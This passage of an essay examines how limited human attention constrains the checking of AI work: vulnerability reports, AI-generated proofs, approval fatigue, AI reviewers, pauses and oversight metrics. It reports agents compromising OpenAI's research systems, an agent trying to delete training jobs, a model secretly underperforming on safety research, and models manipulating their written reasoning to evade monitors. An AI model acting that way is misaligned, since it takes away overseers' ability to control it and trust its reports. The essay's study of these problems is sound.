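The figure of 217 understates the repairs. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, notes that Anthropic's dashboard lists 629 flaws as patched, including some where the maintainers never answered the report. Between 8 September and 2 November, the total grew by nearly 12,000 findings while the ledger recorded only 15 more fixes, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The dashboard gained 208 patches over roughly the same period, up from the 421 that Garrity (2026) reported for early September in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, but that is still less than 2% of the number of new findings. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, which gives it a reason to be hard on a competitor's findings.

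Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company's staff had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws, and that it remained "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to check them. Its new service, *OSS Scanner*, sends reports that no person has reviewed to maintainers who ask for them, which shifts the work of checking from Anthropic's staff to the maintainers.

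Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a program that much other software uses to transfer data. He found that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic did not describe vulnerabilities and six described minor ones. He had not yet decided on the other nine. The severity ratings on reports also don't help maintainers much in deciding what to read first. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

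Organisations with paid staff seem to cope better than volunteers. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*, 2026). In May, it reported that the latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks included more than five times the usual number of patches. These companies were fixing code they knew well, so the comparison with volunteers isn't exact, but it suggests that money can buy a good deal of attention.

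More careful reports also help. KIberblick runs its own scanning project, which checks every finding and attaches a demonstration of the flaw before a maintainer sees it. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. The project is small because checking each finding takes time.

### Mathematics and peer review

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 open problems, and within a day it withdrew three because of errors (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates that a result took on average about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. If a specialist needed a week to read each manuscript, reading them all would take about 15 working years, and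 a week of the specialist's pay would usually be more than the computing cost of a result.

In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), the computer scientists DeMillo and Lipton call the release industrial pollution. They have argued since 1979 that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising and reusing its proof, all of which takes human attention. They object that OpenAI is making mathematicians sort its output without pay, which takes time away from their own research. They also say mathematicians have no duty to read the manuscripts, because whoever produces a result has to show that it matters.

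That is a reasonable response to a long queue, but ignoring the manuscripts risks missing important results. Leech and colleagues judge at least three of the results to be at the level of a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, and someone has to read enough of the 722 manuscripts to find them.

Peer reviewers often missed errors long before AI. In a 2008 study, Sara Schroter and colleagues inserted nine major errors into each paper they sent to 607 reviewers for a medical journal. On average, the reviewers found about three or fewer per paper. More recently, some reviewers have handed the job to AI. Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, estimated that AI wrote about a fifth of the reviews for ICLR 2026, a large AI conference. If so, the organisers often didn't get the expert attention they thought they were getting.

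### Who or what could check instead

An AI reviewer blocked far more dangerous commands than people did in a coding study that an outside firm ran for Anthropic. The 1,053 paid testers didn't know what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the agent's routine requests for permission. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, whereas the AI reviewer in auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

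Having people review commands alongside the AI reviewer would have helped very little. The AI reviewer missed 116 commands, and people caught only six of them, or 5%. They caught about 15% of the commands that the AI reviewer blocked, so they did worse on the ones it missed, where their help was most needed. The testers had less reason to be careful than people working on their own projects, and Anthropic sells the product. But the gap is so large that it would probably remain in a fairer test. A person still has to decide what the AI reviewer should block and how far a user's consent goes.

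A machine-checked proof gives much stronger assurance. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a small program called the kernel checks every step. About 45% of OpenAI's manuscripts came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean. But the kernel can't check whether the code proves the theorem stated in the paper. Of 290 theorems with Lean code, around 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

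Such mismatches can be hard to see. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ if a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is 3 or more. Xena gives a short piece of Lean code that seems to state this but lets a, b and c be any natural number, which in Lean includes 0. This makes the statement false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any attempted proof of it, but if the slip had made the theorem easier instead of false, Lean could have accepted a valid proof of the easier statement.

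People therefore still have to read the statement and the definitions behind it, and these may be short or very long. One of OpenAI's most important results, on where a function that governs the prime numbers can equal zero, has a nine-line statement that uses a standard definition. The company Axiom's proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry, relies on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. That is only 2% of the more than 250,000 lines of code behind the statement, but the post's author has yet to meet anyone who claims to have checked the definitions carefully. The best evidence that they are right is that the proof works, since a misstated classification would probably be false.

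DeMillo and Lipton also ask who checks the checker. In 2026 researchers using AI found several bugs in Lean's kernel, and an invalid disproof of a famous conjecture passed both the kernel and an independent checker. Lean's developers now compare 36 checkers. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) explains that one of them, which he created and which comes with a mathematical proof of its correctness, checked the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. He has never seen an AI agent exploit such a bug unless someone asked it to. People still have to trust something, but several independent checkers deserve more trust than referees who miss most major errors.

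DeMillo and Lipton's last objection is that no one can learn from a proof that no one can read. The objection matters little to an engineer who just needs the result, but a great deal to a student who wants to use the method elsewhere. The student reads the proof to learn the method, so having a machine read it instead wouldn't save the student any work.

Lean can also move the work of checking proofs from readers to writers. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) says that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can now verify their own papers. If journals required this, referees could concentrate on whether the theorem expresses what the author means and whether it is interesting. But *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), written by seven Lean experts, warns that a badly done rush to put everything into Lean would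 probably do lasting damage. One wrong definition in a shared library can affect every theorem that uses it.

Reviewers can also read a random sample closely instead of skimming everything. If they check 300 random items and find no faults, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all items are faulty. This assumes they notice every fault. If they notice only 13.6% of faults, as the testers did, they can be equally confident only that the rate is below about 7%. Sampling also protects poorly against rare disasters, since a fault that occurs once in 100,000 items will almost never be in the sample.

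The sample must also be random. Outside security firms checked 6,376 of Anthropic's findings and judged 94.2% of them valid. A random sample of that size would give the rate for all 37,966 findings to within one percentage point, but Anthropic claims the rate only for the findings the firms reviewed. Anthropic also counts duplicates and flaws that maintainers choose not to fix as valid, so a maintainer may find far fewer of the reports useful.

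Sometimes people only need to check the outcome, not the steps. About a fifth of OpenAI's results were counterexamples, which mathematicians can often test directly without knowing how the AI found them. A company can likewise run a new program on test cases without reading its code. But someone still has to choose the tests, and some harm happens before anyone can check the outcome. Inside Anthropic, an agent once tried to shut down programs across about 2,000 computing units and delete training jobs that were using hundreds of chips. An AI reviewer stopped it before it acted. If people had checked only the outcome, the jobs would already have been deleted.

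### When checking costs more than making

A company that pays $900 to have a report written and $100 to have it checked spends $1,000. If AI writes the report for $1, the total falls to $101, and checking makes up 99% of it. The company could then save at most $1 more on writing, but up to $100 on checking.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a theory of the whole economy on this change. The cost of automating a task falls as compute gets cheaper, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and experience. They conclude that verification is becoming the binding constraint on growth, and that the gap between what agents can do and what people can afford to check is widening. They think chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code became popular first because users can judge each result in seconds.

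Companies may respond by skipping the check. Suppose one report in a hundred contains a mistake that does $50,000 of damage. A $100 check that finds every mistake is well worth doing, because it prevents an average of $500 of damage per report. But if other people suffer nine-tenths of the damage, the company loses an average of only $50 per report by not checking, so skipping the check is cheaper. Catalini and colleagues recommend making companies liable for the losses other people suffer, which would make the check worth paying for. They also expect a market for insuring what agents do.

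The paper predicts that the supply of people who are good at checking work will also shrink. Accountants and lawyers learn to spot mistakes by doing routine work early in their careers, which is the work AI takes over first. Senior experts turn their knowledge into training data for the systems that replace them. The paper suggests that people could practise on AI-generated exercises instead, which might work well where the exercises resemble real cases.

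The weakest part of the theory is the claim that human biology sets the cost of verification. With Lean, people can sometimes replace reading with a machine check that takes little compute, once they agree on the definitions. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence, because both may have the same blind spots. The study with 1,053 testers is evidence against relying on people instead. But it used clearly dangerous commands, whereas shared blind spots matter most for subtle faults.

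The claim that verification "strictly" caps economic value is also too strong. How much verification limits value depends on σ, which measures how easily other checks can replace human ones. The theory doesn't supply a measured value for σ, and it probably varies a great deal between fields. It should be high for proofs and low for deciding whether a school is treating its pupils well.

### Approval without reading

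Human checks slow AI down, but they also protect people from its mistakes. A company can speed up its agents by giving people less time for each check, and its records may not show the loss of protection. If the team with 720 items a day had to clear them all, it would have to cut each check from half an hour to about four minutes. The backlog would disappear, and every item would still have someone's approval.

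Coding agents provide good evidence of how people behave when they have to approve too many actions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, but most of those actions are probably safe, so this doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. An experiment provides stronger evidence because every tester saw a dangerous command. Testers refused it about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session, but about 5% of the time after 50 or more earlier requests.

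Many users no longer review each command. About 62% have at some point turned off permission checks or chosen not to be asked again about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Requiring a person to approve every action could therefore add very little oversight, even if it produces many approvals.

People seem to engage more with a few large decisions than with hundreds of small ones. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests for single actions. These rates don't measure how many dangers users catch, since a user may reject a safe plan just because they want a different approach.

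More reliable agents could make people worse at catching the mistakes that remain. In a 2005 study by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered images for a particular kind of object missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

An AI reviewer could help by increasing the share of dangerous commands among those people read. Suppose that ten of an agent's 10,000 commands are dangerous, and that the AI reviewer flags 89% of dangerous commands and 0.4% of safe ones, as in Anthropic's tests. A person who reads only the flagged commands reads about 49, of which almost one in five is dangerous. But the AI reviewer also misses one dangerous command on average, and that person never sees it.

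## How scarcity changes risk and oversight

A shortage of human attention slows AI down, which gives people more time to catch its mistakes, but the shortage also makes them less likely to catch any given mistake. The other constraints have mixed effects too. Whether a constraint makes AI safer depends on whom it slows down and what people do with the extra time.

### Does delay buy time for oversight?

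In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, growth hardly changes for decades. Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance, in its summary of a talk about the model, puts the delay before explosive growth at 75 years. It suggests that humanity may therefore have time to deal with inequality, political problems and AI's existential risks, such as human extinction. This hope relies on three assumptions:

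1. Constraints delay dangerous AI about as much as they delay economic growth.
2. People use the delay to learn how to control dangerous AI.
3. They can still act on what they have learned.

Dangerous AI may arrive long before explosive economic growth. A model could break into banks' computers while nursing and construction are still much as they are today, because improving a model takes mostly chips and software, while changing the economy also takes robots, permits and years of building. Constraints outside the data centre therefore give people more time to prepare for AI's effects on jobs, but very little extra time for what it can do on a computer.

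Institutions also fall further behind if only AI research speeds up. Suppose legislators need three years to understand a new kind of AI and pass a law about it. If developers produce one new generation a year, the law arrives three generations late, and if AI research becomes four times as fast, it arrives twelve generations late. Anthropic gives elections as an example of a process that more intelligence can't speed up, because a constitution sets their dates. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that rapid progress could push governments into hasty rules that are too broad or impossible to enforce, though it could also spur useful reforms.

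A delay helps when someone learns from it and can still change what happens next. OpenAI's staff used a pause in training in the summer of 2026 to make the company's research systems more secure and to monitor more of what its agents did. But outside evaluators learn nothing from a three-month wait for a company's next model if they have no access to its current one.

Using a delay well also costs money. In slides from February 2026, Jones estimates how much would be worth spending. American policymakers typically value preventing one death at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's income per head. Spread over two decades, it comes to about 5% of national income a year. Jones notes that this estimate leaves out how well the spending would work. He considers a much smaller sum, about $100 billion, easy to justify. He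 doesn't expect AI companies to spend enough on their own, because other people bear most of the risk, and he asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety work.

A government with enough money can buy chips and hire engineers quickly, but few people can judge whether a very capable model is safe, and training more evaluators takes years. If the government waits until the danger is obvious, it may find nobody to hire for this work, however much it can spend.

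### Breaking one link

Jones at first found his own simulations reassuring, because if weak links hold back the economy for decades, they might also hold back dangerous AI. He changed his mind, as he explained in a podcast interview that McDowell (2026) introduces. Making a chain stronger means strengthening every weak link, but destroying it takes only one break. Weak links can therefore slow the benefits of AI without slowing the harm.

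The idea of weak links comes partly from a disaster of this kind. As Conversable Economist recounts, the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 after record cold made its rubber seals brittle, and the accident helped inspire the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 model of production. Jones's examples are attacks on the electricity grid, the financial system or a virology laboratory.

The more computer systems a network depends on, the more likely an attacker is to get into at least one. If a payment network depends on twenty systems, and an attacker has an independent 5% chance of breaking into each, the chance of getting into at least one is 64%. However, many networks can survive the loss of one part. Banks keep backups, and power companies can often send electricity round a failed line. An attacker may have to disable several parts at once, and keep them disabled, to do lasting damage.

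Harmful projects also have weak links. If an AI designed a virus for a terrorist, people would still have to make and test it. Jones imagines a terrorist asking for a virus deadlier than Ebola, and he accepts that this might take several attempts and a laboratory. He argues that the AI could design a hundred viruses, so the plan could work even if most of them failed. But extra designs don't make the production and testing any faster. A secret group faces the same waits as a drug company, and it can't openly recruit staff or order dangerous materials.

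The group does avoid some of the company's constraints, because it needs no approval or patient consent and doesn't have to show that its product works reliably. Unlike natural limits, which slow everyone, rules and careful checking mostly slow those who follow them.

Suppose a harmful project has five essential steps and an amateur group has a 20% chance of managing each. Its chance of completing all five is about 0.03%. If AI makes two of the steps certain to succeed, the chance rises to 0.8%. That is still low for one group, but if a thousand groups try, the expected number of successes rises from about 0.3 to 8. Weak links protect people much less when many groups can try. Jones similarly thinks the world has survived nuclear weapons partly because so few people could launch them.

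Cyberattacks fit Jones's argument best. An attacker with plentiful compute needs no laboratory and can try again within seconds, while defenders often have to wait for people to repair the software. The attacker's advantage is much weaker in biological attacks, as long as someone has to do slow, skilled work with materials that suppliers can refuse to sell.

In his September 2026 essay *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki argues that the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is the need to build defences, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). Kahn calls this circular, since the dangers also come from more powerful AI. Smarter models could still help defenders more than attackers, but only if defenders get them first and can install repairs quickly. If repairs are the slowest step, a model that finds more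 flaws may help attackers more than defenders.

### When the slowest step is a person

The more AI speeds up, the more a company can gain by removing people from its work. Suppose an agent takes an hour to do a task and a person takes another hour to approve it. Dropping the approval makes the process twice as fast. If a better agent does the task in one minute, dropping the approval makes it 61 times as fast. A company that keeps the approval now falls much further behind one that drops it, even though the approval is no less useful than before.

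Gradual disempowerment is the idea that many such decisions could make people lose control of society, without any AI suddenly seizing power. Jedlička (2026) summarises the version that Kulveit and colleagues put forward in 2025 in *Why do we need social singularity?* In this version, AI takes over jobs and then economic decisions, produces much of the culture people consume, and runs a state that works efficiently but gives citizens no real part in governing. Eventually institutions stop serving people, and people can no longer reverse the change.

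People may lose influence while still formally holding their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people working alone will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. The teams may win because they are faster or more capable, even if their work no longer reflects the values of the people in them. A company's headcount would then be a poor measure of how much its employees decide.

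*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, replies that the most convincing versions of the story are about two other risks: misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers or users don't want, and a small group of people taking nearly all the power. Even if nobody earned wages, some people would still own the companies and machines, and governments could tax whatever AI earned. A few dozen people control the leading countries and AI companies. With honest AI advisers, they would see that they were about to lose control, and because there are so few of them, they should be able to agree on how to prevent it.

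The notes include a guess that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either misaligned AI causing a catastrophe or a few people taking power. This is a good objection to the claim that everyone would lose power, but everyone outside a small group still could. Competition could still remove ordinary workers, officials and voters from decisions, and much oversight depends on these people.

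The notes also include an attempt at the strongest case for gradual disempowerment. In this scenario, about 20 leading AI developers are spread across several rival regions, and hundreds of firms adapt their models. Customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down long-term dangers, so careful firms lose business. Agreement is much harder among hundreds of firms than among a few dozen leaders. Plentiful compute makes this scenario more likely, because many more firms could afford to train and run capable models.

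Jedlička objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include the forces that push society towards disaster but leave out those that push back. People form movements, go on strike and pass laws. They also react to what they expect AI to do, just as customers who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Jedlička therefore thinks fear of very advanced AI could cause sudden social upheaval before such AI exists.

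He is right that a forecast that ignores resistance is incomplete, but he doesn't estimate how strong the resistance would be. It is likely to be strongest where people can see the change and have some power over it, as with driverless taxis in New York. Hardly anyone outside a company will notice if its staff start spending four minutes on a check that used to take half an hour. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that people can deal with such problems as they emerge, but people can't do that unless someone measures the problems.

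### Controls that move work elsewhere

OpenAI has published unusually detailed figures on the effects of restricting its own research. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems, the company shut down the service in which it trained agents, later restoring it with much tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results on tasks) for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. Until 6 August, most of the chips used for reinforcement learning on its Astra-class models went to testing the new safety and security measures.

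OpenAI confined Astra to more secure systems on 7 August because of early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while the number allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of that decline. These figures cover only the reinforcement learning that OpenAI analysed. They imply that Astra-class models' share of the chips fell from about a quarter to about a tenth, while the total number of chips fell by about 2%.

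The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* treats this as a measure of what a safety restriction achieves in a company that wanted it to work. The restriction probably helped a lot if OpenAI wanted fewer chips working on a dangerous model outside secure systems. But if the aim was to slow the company's AI research as a whole, moving the chips would have undone much of the effect.

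One week is a short time, and other things may have changed at OpenAI too. If researchers switched to weaker models and ran experiments they had previously thought not worth running, progress could have slowed a lot while the chips stayed in use.

If compute had been plentiful, other projects would already have had all the chips they could use, so the freed chips might have stood idle. Researchers would still have switched to other work. When compute is plentiful, assessing what a control achieves therefore means tracking where researchers, laboratory time or other scarce resources go.

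Work can also move between companies. Anthropic says a pause by one company would mostly change which company leads. A meaningful pause would need several leading developers, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and check that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts and ends a pause and who decides. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a company that secretly continued could take the lead. Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if its main competitors verifiably did the same, but this commits it to little until someone builds a reliable way to check.

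OpenAI suggests that discussions about the pace of AI should also cover what to do with the chips that new controls free up. For example, a rule could reserve some of them for safety research, although that research needs more than chips.

### Automating safety research

In an experiment Anthropic published in April 2026, AI agents did very well on the safety problem of whether a weaker AI model can reliably train a stronger one. People may face a similar problem when they have to supervise AI that is more capable than they are.

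The experiment compared each method with two reference scores. The lower was the weak model's own score, and the upper was the strong model's score after training on correct answers. The result is the share of the gap between them that a method recovers:

share recovered = (score with the method − lower score) / (upper score − lower score)

If the weak model scored 60% and the properly trained strong model 80%, recovering the whole gap would mean reaching 80% without the correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, which would be a score of about 64.6% in this example. Anthropic's agents recovered 97%, which would be 79.4%.

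The agents worked for a total of 800 hours and used about $18,000 worth of compute, or $22.50 an hour. If the two researchers each worked 40 hours, the agents had ten times as much working time. That makes the comparison less even, but it also shows what plentiful compute makes possible. The agents proposed and tested ideas in parallel, shared their findings, and designed every experiment, while people chose the problem and the scoring method.

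However, the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic uses in its products. One plausible reason is that the agents, which could try many ideas against one score, found methods suited to the particular models and test they used. Checking for this requires experiments on larger models, which take longer and need more chips.

The scoring method also wouldn't work in the situation that matters most, when people supervise an AI that solves problems they can't. Anthropic could calculate the upper score because it had the correct answers, which these supervisors wouldn't have. They may be able to test a method on easier problems, but they would then have to judge whether it will still work on harder ones.

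Chan, Padarath and colleagues think safety research may be harder to speed up than research on AI's capabilities, because safety is harder to measure. An AI that hides its misbehaviour can look the same as one that behaves well. At least one leading model has also done worse safety research than it could have, without disclosing this. Agents could therefore produce a lot of safety research that people are unsure how much to trust.

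The same difficulty applies to monitoring AI agents. OpenAI already uses about 20% extra compute for safety monitoring, according to The Next Web. Plentiful compute would make that much less of a burden, but it wouldn't make the results more reliable. OpenAI relies heavily on reading the reasoning that models write down as they work. Pachocki says this is becoming less useful, partly because models are getting better at manipulating their written reasoning and at solving problems without writing any.

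Pachocki expects AI progress to depend increasingly on how much companies trust their monitoring. Monitoring would then limit progress, but only if companies slow down when they don't trust it. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until developers share safety standards, and he wants governments or outside auditors to enforce those standards.

### Measuring whether oversight keeps pace

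Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 measures of how far AI has taken over AI research and how this affects oversight. They define the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Enough people and tools won't close the gap if a company decides not to use them.

The gap can grow even when every agent becomes more reliable. Suppose 2% of an AI's changes to a company's software contain a serious fault that reviewers miss. At 1,000 changes a month, 20 faults get through. If the fault rate halves but the number of changes rises to 8,000 a month, 80 get through. The need for oversight also rises if agents make more important decisions, such as whether to begin a large training run.

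Four of the proposed measures are especially relevant:

| Measure | What it could reveal | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of deliberate sabotage that oversight catches in tests | Whether the checks would stop an AI that was trying to do harm | Tests may differ from real work |
| Faults in random samples of AI work, grouped by how people reviewed it | How much gets past each kind of review | Some faults may never come to light |
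| Time researchers spend checking AI work | How much checking people do | Time spent doesn't measure concentration |
| Real attempts by AI to undermine research | Whether AI needs closer supervision | A low count may mean that AI hides its attempts well |

The most direct measure of the gap is the rate of faults in AI work, but Chan and colleagues think it would take companies the most effort to collect. Companies would have to record which work AI did, how people checked it and when they found each fault. They could more easily begin with surveys about AI's part in major decisions, records of how researchers spend their time, and lists of what agents may do without approval.

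Companies could also compare how much AI speeds up their safety teams with how much it speeds up their other teams. If safety work became twice as fast while other research became four times as fast, the company would know before an accident that its safety research was falling behind.

Companies have reasons to keep some of these numbers private. Records of sabotage could reveal weaknesses to attackers, and figures on compute could help competitors. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the most sensitive numbers confidentially, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. OpenAI says it and other developers should have to report publicly on their progress towards AI that improves itself. Such reports would help outsiders judge how fast AI research is moving, but they would also need to know how well people are checking that research.

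No single number is enough to tell whether human oversight is keeping up with AI agents. At OpenAI, people intervened in over half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. If that share fell to a tenth, the agents might have become much more reliable, or researchers might have stopped paying attention. Planting known faults in the agents' work would help distinguish these explanations. If people intervened less often but still caught as many of the planted faults, the agents would probably have improved, whereas catching fewer would mean oversight was falling behind.
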